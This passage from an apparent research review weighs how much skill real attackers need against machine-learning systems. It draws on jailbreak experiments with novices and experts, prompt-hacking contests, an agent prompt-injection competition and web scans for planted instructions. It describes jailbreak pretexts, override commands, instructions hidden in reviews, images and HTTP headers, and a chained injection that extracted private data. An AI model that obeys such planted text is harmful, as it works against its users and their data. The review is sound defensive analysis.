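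An attacker who does not query the classifier can make changes blindly or train a surrogate model on similar traffic. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* describes blind changes as inconsistent, and an outsider may find it hard to get surrogate training traffic that resembles a particular company's. The paper also reports that regular retraining can weaken gradient attacks even if the new training data contains no adversarial examples.

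Detectors that use few features may be harder to attack. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, attack success rates rose steeply as the number of features increased from 30 to 123, which fits Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that many small changes add up.

How widely these findings apply depends partly on whether the model stays secret. Gmail's file-type model was also part of an internal security system, but anyone could download its parameters. A company that built its intrusion detector on a published model might have the same problem. Limits on changing features don't rule out evasion either. The malware researchers found room for changes in comments and unused fields. Apruzzese and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which adding a few junk bytes to network traffic got it past detectors of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers.

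The argument about queries also applies less to phishing filters that run in a browser, because an attacker can test those on their own computer. The Carleton researchers object mostly to calculated attacks. They accept that blind changes are feasible, and in the phishing experiments such changes sometimes worked very well without any queries. An attacker who sends enough traffic or puts up enough pages may not mind that most attempts fail.

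## Studies of novices and experts attacking language models

Researchers carried out the attacks in the poisoning and evasion experiments themselves, so the skill grades had to be judgements. The evidence for attacks on language models is more direct, because researchers have recorded thousands of other people trying them, including people who said they knew little about such attacks.

### Ninety-two people and one forbidden request

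Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, ran an experiment comparing novices with experts. They recruited 92 people who had used ChatGPT before, through social media and word of mouth, and asked them to rate their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. They classed the half who rated themselves 5 or less as novices and the half who rated themselves 6 or more as experts. Half of each group could ask ChatGPT for help with their prompts, which made four groups of 23.

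The researchers asked every participant to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. They explained what a jailbreak was but gave no examples. Participants could try as often as they liked and stop whenever they wanted. Annotators then scored each response from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a detailed answer.

The experts were more likely than the novices to reach a best score of 2 or 3 and to succeed several times in different ways. Some novices scored 0 on every attempt, but enough succeeded for Yu and colleagues to conclude that people often wrote working jailbreaks "regardless of their expertise in LLMs" (large language models). That wording goes slightly too far, because expertise seemed to help. The experiment supports the narrower claim that people could succeed without it.

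Of the 46 novices, 39 began by simply typing the forbidden request, compared with 11 of the 46 experts. This never worked. Then 21 of the novices changed the request slightly, for example by telling the model to override its restrictions, and that didn't work either. Most experts imitated jailbreaks they already knew, often using the same key phrases.

Novices who got further had to come up with their own approach, and their ideas were more varied than the experts'. Some claimed that the fake story would protect somebody from harm. Yu and colleagues had already sorted 448 published jailbreaks into categories, but they counted this pretext as a new type. Everyone who tried it got at least one detailed answer.

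Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.12), although with 46 people in each group the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. Nine people asked ChatGPT to write the whole jailbreak, and it refused. Others did better by asking for a harmless-looking part of one, such as a list of possible excuses. According to the researchers, working with ChatGPT tended to take more knowledge than writing a prompt alone, so this kind of help may be most useful to people who already have that knowledge and need less help.

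### What the self-ratings leave open

Self-ratings reflect confidence as well as knowledge, so some of the "experts" may have overrated themselves and some of the "novices" may have underrated themselves. Such errors usually make two groups look more alike than they are, so expertise could matter more than the experiment suggests. The study also provides little evidence about the most skilled attackers, because few participants rated themselves 8 or above. Yu and colleagues accept that self-rating weakens the comparison between the groups, but argue that it doesn't affect their main finding that ordinary users can write jailbreaks.

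Participants rated only their knowledge of jailbreaking, so a professional programmer who had never tried it would count as a novice. The experiment therefore can't show whether knowledge of programming or machine learning helps, but it does show that people can succeed without using either, since everyone attacked the model by typing ordinary text.

The task was also fairly easy. In a separate test, Yu and colleagues tried published jailbreaks on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 with six categories of forbidden request. The models refused requests for misinformation, which includes fake news, least often. They gave some answer other than a refusal 31% to 40% of the time, depending on the type of jailbreak, compared with 4% to 16% for explicit content. GPT-4 also resisted the jailbreaks better than the other two models. A novice who got a fake news story out of GPT-3.5 might have failed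 with a different request or a stronger model.

### Two contests in 2023

Two large public events had already shown that many people could attack language models, though neither measured how skilled they were.

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes an online competition that attracted more than 2,800 people from over 50 countries. It had ten challenges, each based on an application such as a translation bot. Participants had to make the model print a set phrase or reveal a secret hidden in its instructions. They could choose GPT-3, ChatGPT or FLAN-T5, an open model from Google. The prizes totalled $37,500.

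The organisers thought their challenges were robust, but participants solved nine of the ten within a few days. Nobody solved the tenth, which accepted only emojis and may have no solution.

The competition also shows how much a success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. In the playground, where people tried out ideas, 7.7% of about 560,000 prompts worked, or about one in 13. Of the roughly 42,000 prompts that people entered for scoring, 83.2% worked, presumably because they had tested most of them first. The second figure alone leaves out most of the failed attempts.

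The participants chose to enter a prompt-hacking competition, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most people, and many may have been more skilled. Schulhoff and colleagues report that participants wrote most of the prompts by hand, though some teams built software to test them.

The other event took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Mislove (2023), in *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, called it the first public assessment of its kind. Leading AI companies provided the models, and visitors tried to make them produce false claims, show bias or give away private data. One participant got a chatbot to reveal a credit card number it was supposed to keep secret, according to Michigan Public's *What happens when thousands of hackers try to break AI chatbots* (2023).

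KQED reported at the time that the organisers wanted to involve people whom AI companies don't usually ask to test their models. Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* reports that the participants included 220 community college students. Participants had 17,469 conversations with the models in total, averaging about nine messages each. These figures show that a varied group could take part, but they don't compare how well students and experienced hackers did.

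### Who copies attacks that work

If an attack is a piece of text, someone who couldn't have written it can still copy it. A game called Tensor Trust provides unusually detailed evidence of how often people copy attacks.

Each player in the game owns a virtual bank account, which a language model guards. The owner writes instructions telling the model to answer "access granted" only when it receives a secret code. Other players try to break in by sending the model text, and take some of the balance if it lets them in. Owners can see the full text of every attack on their account, the model's reply and whether the attack succeeded. They can use this history to repair their defences or reuse the text to attack someone else.

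In *What Victims Take Away* (October 2026), Chen, Zheng and Zhu analysed all 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024. About 416,000 were attacks on other players, and 7.9% of those succeeded. The rest were tests that players ran for themselves.

The researchers wanted to know whether players copied the attacks they received or would have used the same texts anyway. For each new attack a player received, the researchers picked up to five comparison texts that the player hadn't received. Other players had sent these texts within the previous 24 hours to accounts with similar balances and the same model. The researchers then checked whether the player used the received attack or any of the comparison texts against somebody else in the following week.

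Players reused 10.0% of the attacks that had beaten them, 0.7% of the attacks that had failed against them, and 0.03% of the comparison texts. Of the successful attacks that players reused within two weeks, they reused 81% within the first day. The records don't show which entries players opened, so the results don't prove that seeing an attack caused its reuse, but few other explanations would fit both the size of the gap in reuse rates and the speed of reuse.

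Copied texts were also more effective than new ones. Chen and colleagues examined about 300,000 attacks on other players, leaving out very short texts and those that contained the secret code. They sorted these by where the attacker could have got the text:

| What happened before the attacker first used the text | Share of attacks | Share of successful hijacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker had received the same text | 8.9% | 23.2% | 16.4% |
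| The attacker had received a similar text | 10.7% | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| Nobody had used the text in the game | 74.5% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Others had used it, but the attacker hadn't received it | 5.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

A hijack here means getting the model to grant access without first finding out the code. Copied texts succeeded four times as often as new ones, but copying would not necessarily make a player four times as successful, because players mostly copied texts that had already worked, while the new texts included everyone's failed experiments. The players who copied were also among the most active attackers.

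The results are hard to apply to novices. Players who had attacked nobody in the previous week hardly ever reused a text, even one that had just beaten them. Players who had made at least 50 attacks that week were 17.4 percentage points more likely to reuse a successful attack than a failed one. Only 6 of the 3,244 players who attacked others began with a text they had received.

That last figure may understate how inclined beginners were to copy. Only 77 players had received an attack before making their first, so the others had nothing in their history to copy. Six out of 77 is about 8%, but the numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion. The records also can't show whether a beginner found a text on a forum, where collections of jailbreaks were easy to find. Tensor Trust shows that active players copied attacks that worked. It is still unclear how well a complete beginner would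 do with a copied text, particularly as the game used models from 2023 and rewarded players with virtual money.

### Attacking agents that other people use

A more recent competition tested newer models against a more serious kind of attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. The security company Gray Swan AI hosted the competition with support from AI companies and the UK government's AI Security Institute, and offered $40,000 in prizes.

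In each scenario, an agent worked for a user and read material that an attacker could add text to. For example, a user asked a shopping assistant to post a five-star review, and the attacker controlled the text of an existing review that the assistant read first. The attacker had to make the assistant post a one-star review and tell the user that everything had gone as planned. Other scenarios involved agents that wrote software or operated a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user didn't reveal the attack.

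The competition had 464 participants, who made 271,588 attempts to attack 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These participants knew far more than most real attackers would. They could read the user's conversation with the agent, knew which action they had to cause, and saw how the agent responded to each attempt. Somebody who hides text in a product review normally has to guess what the user will ask and which tools the agent has, and may never find out what happened. The organisers had also asked companies to switch off extra filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit on how vulnerable the agents are to a single planted text.

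However, attackers would have succeeded more often if they hadn't had to hide the attack from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but in nearly half of those cases its reply failed the other tests.

### Fifty people and most of the successes

The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the attempts, and the 50 most successful for about 88% of the successes. Dziemian and colleagues say this suggests that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results.

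Effort could explain the figures at least as well. If the two groups of 50 were mostly the same people, they made about 4,800 attempts each, while the other 414 participants averaged about 79. The leaders and the other participants would then both have succeeded about once in every 31 attempts, and the leaders would have had more successes because they tried about 60 times as often.

Skill could still have played a part. The leaders may have spent more of their time on difficult models, which would lower their success rate. People who do well early also have more reason to continue, so skill may explain some of the extra effort. The competition didn't measure anyone's experience beforehand, so its results can't be used to separate these explanations.

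### How far persistence goes

If effort matters this much, it helps to know how many attempts an attacker would need. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the result of one attempt has no effect on the next. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For a 50% chance of at least one success, *n* has to be at least ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *p*). The competition's success rates give these numbers:

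| Success rate per attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 139 | 598 |
| 3.2% (all models together) | 22 | 93 |
| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 8 | 34 |

By this calculation, anyone could expect to succeed against the weakest model in an afternoon, and a patient person would have a good chance against the strongest. This is a good reason not to treat a 0.5% success rate as safe. But the calculation doesn't reliably predict how a particular attacker will do, because attempts aren't independent.

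Some scenarios are much harder than others. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, an average of roughly 324 per scenario. If every attempt had had a 0.5% chance of success, about 7 scenarios would have withstood every attempt, but 24 did. Participants didn't spread their attempts evenly, which probably explains part of the difference but is unlikely to explain all of it.

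The figure of 139 averages two groups of scenarios and is not accurate for either, so the odds for an attacker with a particular goal depend on which group that goal falls into. If attempts had been evenly spread, the success rate within those 13 scenarios would have been about 1.4%, and an attacker would need 49 attempts for a 50% chance of success. In the other 24, hundreds of attempts by many different people had all failed.

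Attempts by the same person also tend to resemble one another. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, some novices kept making small changes to a refused request, repeating an idea that didn't work. A second attempt by one of these novices was much less useful than one by somebody with a different idea.

An attacker who finds something that works can reuse it, so one success makes the next more likely. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against several models began to rise faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found a text that worked and started reusing it.

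Chance also affects whether an attack succeeds, because a model can respond differently to the same text. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models, many failed. Schulhoff and colleagues found at least 6,000 prompts that worked only some of the time. An attacker who gets a refusal might therefore succeed by sending the same text again, but a prompt that has worked once may fail later, which matters a great deal if the attacker gets only one chance at the real target.

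### Trying, succeeding once and succeeding reliably

Anyone who can use a chatbot, novice or expert, can try to jailbreak it. An indirect attack also requires putting the text somewhere the model will read it, but that can be as easy as writing a product review.

A novice's chance of succeeding even once depends heavily on the model and the request. Against GPT-3.5, failed attempts were often close to working. Yu and colleagues took 766 prompts that had failed in their experiment and built a system in which one language model reworded each prompt and another scored the answers. Within 100 rounds, reworded versions of 729 prompts had produced a fake news story. The other 37 prompts were short, simple requests of the kind that novices usually started with.

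The system needed no skill from the person whose prompt it improved, because it made three kinds of change that the researchers had identified by studying successful jailbreaks. A novice who was just as patient but lacked that knowledge might never make the right changes. On the Common Criteria scale, an attacker with this kind of knowledge counts as proficient.

Experts' clearest advantage is that they succeed repeatedly, on different models and for different purposes. Dziemian and colleagues searched the successful attacks for texts that worked widely with only small changes. The largest group contained 63 nearly identical texts, all from one participant, that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Each of the next three groups also came from a single participant. These groups are better evidence of unusual skill than the total number of successes, because effort alone doesn't explain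 why a text works so widely.

Success against a weak model is a poor guide to success against a strong one. Dziemian and colleagues took a sample of 2,679 successful attacks and tried each attack on every model. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the easier targets, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. So the novices' success against GPT-3.5 doesn't indicate that they would succeed against newer models.

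Programming becomes more useful at this level. Some of the leading HackAPrompt teams wrote software to share prompts, test them in bulk and shorten them. The software let them test many more prompts than they could have typed by hand, but they didn't need it to make a model misbehave.

A novice can get some of this reliability by copying an expert's text, but only until the target changes. When Tensor Trust players returned to the game within a week of a break-in, they changed their defences 78% of the time. Chen and colleagues found that when attackers used the same or a similar text before and after the change, its success rate fell from 54% to 24% against the changed account but stayed almost the same against other players. A novice whose copied text stops working can look for an account that is still vulnerable or wait for somebody to publish a new text, while an expert who understands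 why the old text worked can try to adapt it.

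## What scans of the live web show attackers doing

To find out what attackers do outside experiments and competitions, several research teams have searched the public web for instructions aimed at AI systems. Another team studied phishing pages that had got past a detector in commercial use.

### Google's search for planted instructions

In April 2026, Google published *AI threats in the wild*, a report by Thomas Brunner, Yu-Han Liu and Moni Pande. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month. Searching for typical attack phrases mostly turns up articles and research papers about prompt injection, so they filtered the pages in three steps. Software first picked out pages containing common phrases, such as "if you are an AI". Gemini then classified each suspicious passage by its intent and by whether it fitted the rest of the page. Finally,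 people checked the results.

Many of the planted instructions were pranks, such as invisible text asking AI assistants to change their tone. Some authors wanted summaries of their pages to include useful context. Businesses asked assistants to recommend them over their rivals. Other sites tried to keep AI systems away, and one lured them to a page that never finishes loading. A few instructions were meant to steal data, and several told an agent to delete all the files on its user's computer.

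Google's researchers found little sophistication in any of this. The attempts at data theft were especially crude, and they saw no significant use of the advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025. They thought the file-deleting commands were unlikely to work. Most of the authors seemed to be individuals experimenting or joking on their own websites. Search promotion was more advanced, and one long text looked like the output of automated marketing software.

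The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no totals, so the number of cases could have risen from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. Common Crawl also doesn't collect exactly the same pages each month, which could explain part of the change.

### How many there are and who plants them

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 collection, or 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, separate websites). They used 3,963 search phrases, which they built by taking typical phrases from earlier research and industry reports and swapping in synonyms. The search produced 27,860 matches. After grouping similar matches and reviewing them, they confirmed 12,075 as planted instructions. The rest were mostly harmless text such as tutorials, news and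 code samples.

The planted instructions were on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000, and those pages belonged to only 285 hosts. Site operators had planted 81% of the instructions. Another 18% came from people who supply content to someone else's site, for example by posting a job advertisement. Fewer than 2% were in comments and other visitor posts, although this is the easiest route for an attacker without a website.

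The researchers added examples from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. This brought the collection to 15,387 instructions on 2,042 hosts, which they sorted by apparent purpose:

| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the model's work | 8,894 | 1,864 | Produce random or endless text |
| Protecting content or personal information | 4,093 | 1,795 | Don't reuse this page or train on it |
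| Exposing AI bots | 3,096 | 245 | Include a telltale word in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Do some unrelated task |
| Promoting a person, product or site | 1,521 | 139 | Give praise, a citation or a good review |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 | Reveal secret keys or the developer's instructions |

The rows add up to more than 15,387 because some instructions had several purposes. The researchers class disruption as offensive, but much of it appears to come from site owners who object to AI companies taking their content. In one example, the author demands random numbers and then claims that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their own intellectual property. Some of the instructions meant to expose bots are in job advertisements, where they can catch applicants who let AI write their application. Fewer than 0.1% of the instructions were attempts to steal data.

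The totals also overstate how many people are involved. 54 templates, each a single wording with small variations, account for 95% of the instructions. One template, a request for a story on a given subject, appears on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. Another appears on 1,018 hosts, almost exactly once on each. An unusual type of HTTP header (information a web server sends with a page but browsers don't display) appears on 1,017 hosts. These are probably largely the same hosts, so one person or program could be responsible for half the websites in the collection.

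Khodayari and colleagues looked up the pages from Common Crawl in an archive of older versions. Of the pages they could find from a year earlier, 66% already contained a planted instruction, so most of these weren't part of a recent wave of attacks.

### Simple text from people with technical knowledge

Writing these instructions takes almost no skill, but placing them often takes more. About 87% of the instructions were invisible to an ordinary visitor, and roughly half were in HTTP headers. Hiding a sentence in a page takes some knowledge of HTML, the code web pages are written in, and adding a header usually means changing a server's settings.

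Many of the attackers are therefore probably web developers, or people with similar knowledge, who chose to write something simple. On the Common Criteria scale, they would count as laymen in prompt attacks but proficient in running websites. Crude attacks are common among those the scans can find, but the scans don't show complete beginners carrying them out.

### How often models follow the instructions

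Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the instructions work by picking 100 distinct instructions at random and asking 13 language models to summarise the pages containing them. They supplied each page in four formats: plain text, HTML, the server's complete response with its headers, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of the 5,200 trials, or 1.6%.

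The smallest models, with up to 8 billion parameters, followed the instruction in 8% of the plain-text trials, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups of models. Converting a page to plain text removes the evidence that somebody hid a sentence, such as the watering-can seller's white lettering. When models received the complete server response, the rate was only 0.2%. But those responses were so long that models failed to produce a usable summary in about a quarter of the trials, so the low rate doesn't mean they resisted the attack well.

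Two of the models were closed-source, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Together they followed 5 instructions in 800 trials and pointed out the attack in a quarter of those trials. In six trials across all the models, a model warned about the planted instruction but followed it anyway.

None of the models had tools, so the test doesn't measure how often an agent would take a harmful action. The low rates may also be due as much to the texts as to the models, since almost all the texts are simple orders to abandon the task. People planting instructions on the web could probably succeed much more often by imitating a trusted source, as Ye and colleagues did.

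### What security companies report

Security companies can use telemetry, the data collected by their own products and scanners, to find pages that a public archive misses. They also sell protection against the attacks they describe. *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), from Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, opens with a list of the company's products that help against such attacks. The report presents twelve cases as evidence that attackers are already using planted instructions in real attacks.

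The most common aim in Unit 42's data was to make a model produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). The report doesn't give the number of cases behind these percentages. It also grades severity by what the attacker wanted, without considering whether the attack would work. A sentence telling a model to delete its database is rated "critical" even if no agent with access to a database ever reads the page.

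Unit 42 has a commercial reason to emphasise sophisticated attacks, but about 85% of the methods it recorded for getting round a model's safeguards were social engineering, such as claiming special authority or presenting the request as an official test. Tricks with data formats made up 7%, and repeating the command in several languages made up 2%.

The clearest exception was a scam advertisement containing 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. Some were encoded, and a script assembled others after the page had loaded. Whoever built the page, or the tool that produced it, knew a lot about web programming. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack getting past an ad-checking system in use.

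*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani, April 2026) describes ten pages found by searching for four phrases. Sewani works for the security company Forcepoint and ends the report by telling customers that they are protected. The attackers wanted, among other things, to take payments, steal secret keys and delete files. One page used invisible text to make an assistant send its users to a particular website, a pattern that Sewani said takes "zero technical sophistication".

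Sewani also argued that templates shared across several websites suggest organised tools rather than isolated experiments. They may, but people also copy text by hand, as the Tensor Trust players did after an attack beat them. Khodayari and colleagues found much more reuse and still said that their data didn't show coordination. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which compared the Google and Forcepoint reports, noted that neither team had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. The text that looked like the output of marketing software is better evidence of tools, but its purpose was promotion.

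The vendors' cases aren't fully independent, because both reports include the same website, whose author tried to get agents to send $5,000 through PayPal. Google has its own interest, since it makes AI products that read web pages and benefits if people consider those products safe. Despite their different interests, all three companies found mostly simple attacks.

### Phishing pages that got past a working detector

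Most of the planted instructions probably fail. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) looked at attacks that had succeeded against at least one defence. The researchers, from academia and industry, couldn't identify any attacker who calculates gradients. Working with a security company, they collected 100 real phishing pages that had evaded the company's machine-learning detector. Two researchers then tried to infer how each one had evaded detection.

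Yuan and colleagues later used these pages in their study of whether people notice changes to phishing pages, and list the tactics:

| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Changed style of the company's name | 25 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No visible logo | 13 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Patterns in the background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

Some pages used more than one tactic. A person could make most of these changes with an image editor or by editing the page's code, and none requires knowledge of gradients. Researchers tried similarly easy changes on phishing detectors in the laboratory, but criminals used these on pages that evaded a commercial product.

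As Yuan and colleagues point out, only the phisher could confirm what a change was for. Someone who left out a logo may have been careless. It's also hard to tell by eye whether a program calculated a background pattern, so a calculated pattern may have been mistaken for a simple change. The sample is small and covers only one company's detector, but it shows that pages with simple changes got past a working detector. A missing logo has the same effect on the software whether or not the phisher planned it.

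Phishers can be skilled in other ways. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied phishing messages that recipients at five companies reported over ten months, after the messages had passed every layer of security. The researchers describe a rise in sophisticated evasion, and had to build their own software to overcome cloaking, in which a site shows harmless content to a security scanner and the phishing page to the victim. Cloaking requires web programming but no knowledge of machine learning.

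### What a search for known phrases misses

These teams' search methods partly determined what they found. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the planted instructions tell the model to override its task. But they searched for phrases from known attacks, and many of those phrases were override commands. The search would usually have missed subtler text that contained none of the phrases.

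Searches for particular phrases are likely to miss some of the most effective attacks. The watering-can seller could politely ask for a recommendation without using any of the phrases, and text that imitates a trusted source doesn't need them either.

Khodayari and colleagues therefore call their count a lower bound. They list other things it may miss, including disguised text, languages other than English and instructions inside images. A site could also use cloaking to show an instruction only to AI agents, in which case Common Crawl would store a harmless version of the page.

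Common Crawl also leaves out most social media, and it has no access to private emails or company documents. Email may suit a serious attacker better than a web page, because it can reach the AI assistant of a particular person or company. Attacks by email are also harder to study. Boulila and colleagues could rely on employees to report phishing because they could see it, but someone who receives an email with a hidden instruction may notice nothing unusual.

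Data poisoning is even harder to find with these scans. A false claim that one company's aircraft are better than another's looks like any other opinion, so there is no typical phrase to search for. The scans therefore provide almost no evidence about whether anyone is poisoning training data through the web.

### Why the attacks look so simple

One explanation is that simple attacks are enough. The phishing pages support this, since they evaded a real detector. The evidence is weaker for planted instructions, which worked in only 1.6% of the summary trials, but many of the people who plant them don't need a high success rate. Leaving a sentence on a page for years takes almost no effort, and a business that wants recommendations gains something even if only a few assistants follow the instruction.

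It is also possible that few serious attackers have started using planted instructions. The 13 attempts at data theft among more than 15,000 instructions fit this explanation, as does the absence of attack methods researchers had already published. Google suggests that such attacks haven't been worth the effort, because AI systems often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably even after an attacker had taken control. It expects more and better attacks as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work.

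A later search, Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026), also found prompt injections in only "a few" of the 584,107 files it covered. Websites provide these files specifically for AI systems to read, so they are an obvious place to put an injection.

The remaining explanation is that serious attackers are active but the scans don't find them. The scam advertisement shows that at least one attacker with a financial motive had considerable technical skill. That page was unusually easy to find because its author put 24 instructions on it and left some in plain wording. An attacker who hid a single, carefully worded instruction would be much less likely to appear in any of these reports.

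The scans cover enough public web pages to suggest that obvious attempts at theft are rare there, and so far there is little sign of a large hidden campaign. They are much less reassuring about email and company documents, where the mix of attacks is probably different and a successful one could be worth more. Companies that run AI agents are better placed to investigate, since they can check their records for instructions their agents read and followed.

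## Incidents and practitioners' reports

Companies can find attacks in their own records that no scan of the public web would reveal, but they rarely publish their findings. Most of what outsiders know comes from a few public incidents, professional testers, and surveys in which practitioners describe attacks anonymously.

### Poisoning by users and by data labellers

In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations with people on Twitter. Users got it to produce racist tweets, which caused a public outcry. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, call this poisoning and point out that ordinary people did it. They needed a Twitter account and some idea that Tay would learn from them, but they didn't need to write a program.

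Microsoft had made the attack easy by letting Tay update its model from live Twitter data without anyone having to approve the changes. Raff and colleagues think human review of the data and each new version would have reduced the risk considerably, at little cost.

The tweets were public, so the outcome is well documented. The mechanism is less clear, because Raff and colleagues don't explain how particular messages changed the model. Some of the tweets may have been responses to what a user had just typed, with no change to the model.

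Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. One respondent reported that a partner company's employees, whose job was to label training data, felt threatened by automation and would "either stall or sabotage the labeling effort". Only the sabotage would count as data poisoning. An employee can do it by deliberately choosing wrong labels, which requires access to the labels but no programming or knowledge of machine learning.

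The evidence for this case is a single anonymous reply. The respondent didn't name the company or say how many labels were wrong, and may have misjudged the labellers' motives.

### Getting past four kinds of filter

In 2019 Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the security company Skylight Cyber published a way to evade Cylance, an antivirus product that used machine learning to detect malware. The product also had a whitelist meant to prevent false alarms. The researchers reverse-engineered the product and found which pieces of text triggered the whitelist. When they added that text to malicious files, Cylance classified the files as harmless.

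Raff and colleagues describe Ashkenazy and Zini's attack as a rediscovery of the good word attack that Lowd and Meek tried on spam filters 14 years earlier. Lowd and Meek's spammer needed thousands of test emails to find good words, but Ashkenazy and Zini could get theirs from the product itself, because antivirus companies sell their software to home users.

Reverse-engineering a finished program takes an expert, but once somebody has published text that evades detection, a criminal who already has malware only needs to add the text to it. Cylance's makers changed the product after the disclosure, and Raff and colleagues report no confirmed use of the method by criminals.

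Another attack, on a spam filter made by the company Proofpoint, required expertise at nearly every step. The attackers noticed that the filter added information to the emails it processed. They used this information to train a surrogate model, as Demontis and colleagues did in the laboratory, and changes that fooled the surrogate also fooled the real filter. Raff and colleagues considered the risk low because the attack left the rest of Proofpoint's detection system untouched.

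Criminals obtained $77 million by deceiving a facial recognition system that a Chinese government tax office used to validate invoices for payment. They stole photographs of other people and used deepfakes, which are realistic computer-generated imitations, to make the faces respond as a live person's would. They then submitted invoices under the stolen identities. Raff and colleagues take this account from a 2021 report in the *Wall Street Journal*.

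The criminals had to know how the identity check worked and how to make a convincing deepfake, but it isn't clear whether they wrote any software. Raff and colleagues class the fraud as evasion, though the system may well have matched each face to the right person. It failed to detect that the person wasn't really there.

A respondent to Grosse and colleagues' survey reported seeing the easiest of these evasion attacks. Users posted different comments to find out what triggered the company's abuse and spam filters, then told other people what they had learned. This took an account and some patience, and the people who received the advice didn't have to experiment themselves. The respondent didn't say how often the advice worked.

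The skill grades below are estimates on the Common Criteria scale.

| Case | What the attackers changed | Skill to work it out | Skill to repeat it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Messages the model learned from | Layman | Layman, while the model kept learning | Public tweets, but an unclear mechanism |
| Sabotaged labels | Training labels | Layman | Layman with the same job | One anonymous reply |
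| Comments that avoid a filter | Input | Layman with patience | Layman | One anonymous reply |
| Tax office fraud | Input | Proficient | Proficient | Newspaper report of a crime |
| Cylance | Input | Expert | Layman to proficient, with existing malware | Published by researchers and fixed by the company |
| Proofpoint | Input | Expert | Proficient | Disclosed to the company |

### Poisoned training data and poisoned documents

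Of these six cases, only the sabotaged labels and probably Tay changed what a model learned. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such cases from planting text that a model only looks up, which people also call poisoning.

Somebody who claims to have "poisoned" a chatbot with a web page may have affected its training data or only its search results. One way to check is to ask the same question with web search switched off. If the page no longer affects the answer, the chatbot was probably only looking it up.

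Pustozerova and colleagues list several recent security flaws in agents, including EchoLeak (2025) and ShareLeak (2026), which involve the data an agent handles. Both have CVE numbers, which identify publicly catalogued flaws so that companies can track and repair them. A CVE number alone doesn't show that an attacker has used the flaw, or how much skill that would take.

### What Microsoft's testers found

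Microsoft has a team that attacks the company's own AI products before criminals can, a practice known as red teaming. By October 2024 the team had tested over 100 products in more than 80 operations. One conclusion in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) is "You don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system".

Bullwinkel and colleagues report that basic methods often worked as well as gradient attacks, and sometimes better. They give practical reasons for this. Gradient attacks need a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't provide. The model is also only one part of a product, so an attacker may find it easier to exploit the way the parts fit together.

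In one example, the testers tried to get a model that accepts both text and images to help with illegal activities. It usually refused typed requests but often complied when they put the instructions on an image. Anyone who can add a caption to a photograph could repeat this, although the testers found the method only after trying several others.

Another operation was much harder. The testers first used prompt injections in a language with little training text available to discover the names of functions inside the application. They then planted an indirect injection that made the system write a script to call those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. They wrote all the injections by hand and never calculated a gradient, but they had to understand how the application worked and how to combine several weaknesses.

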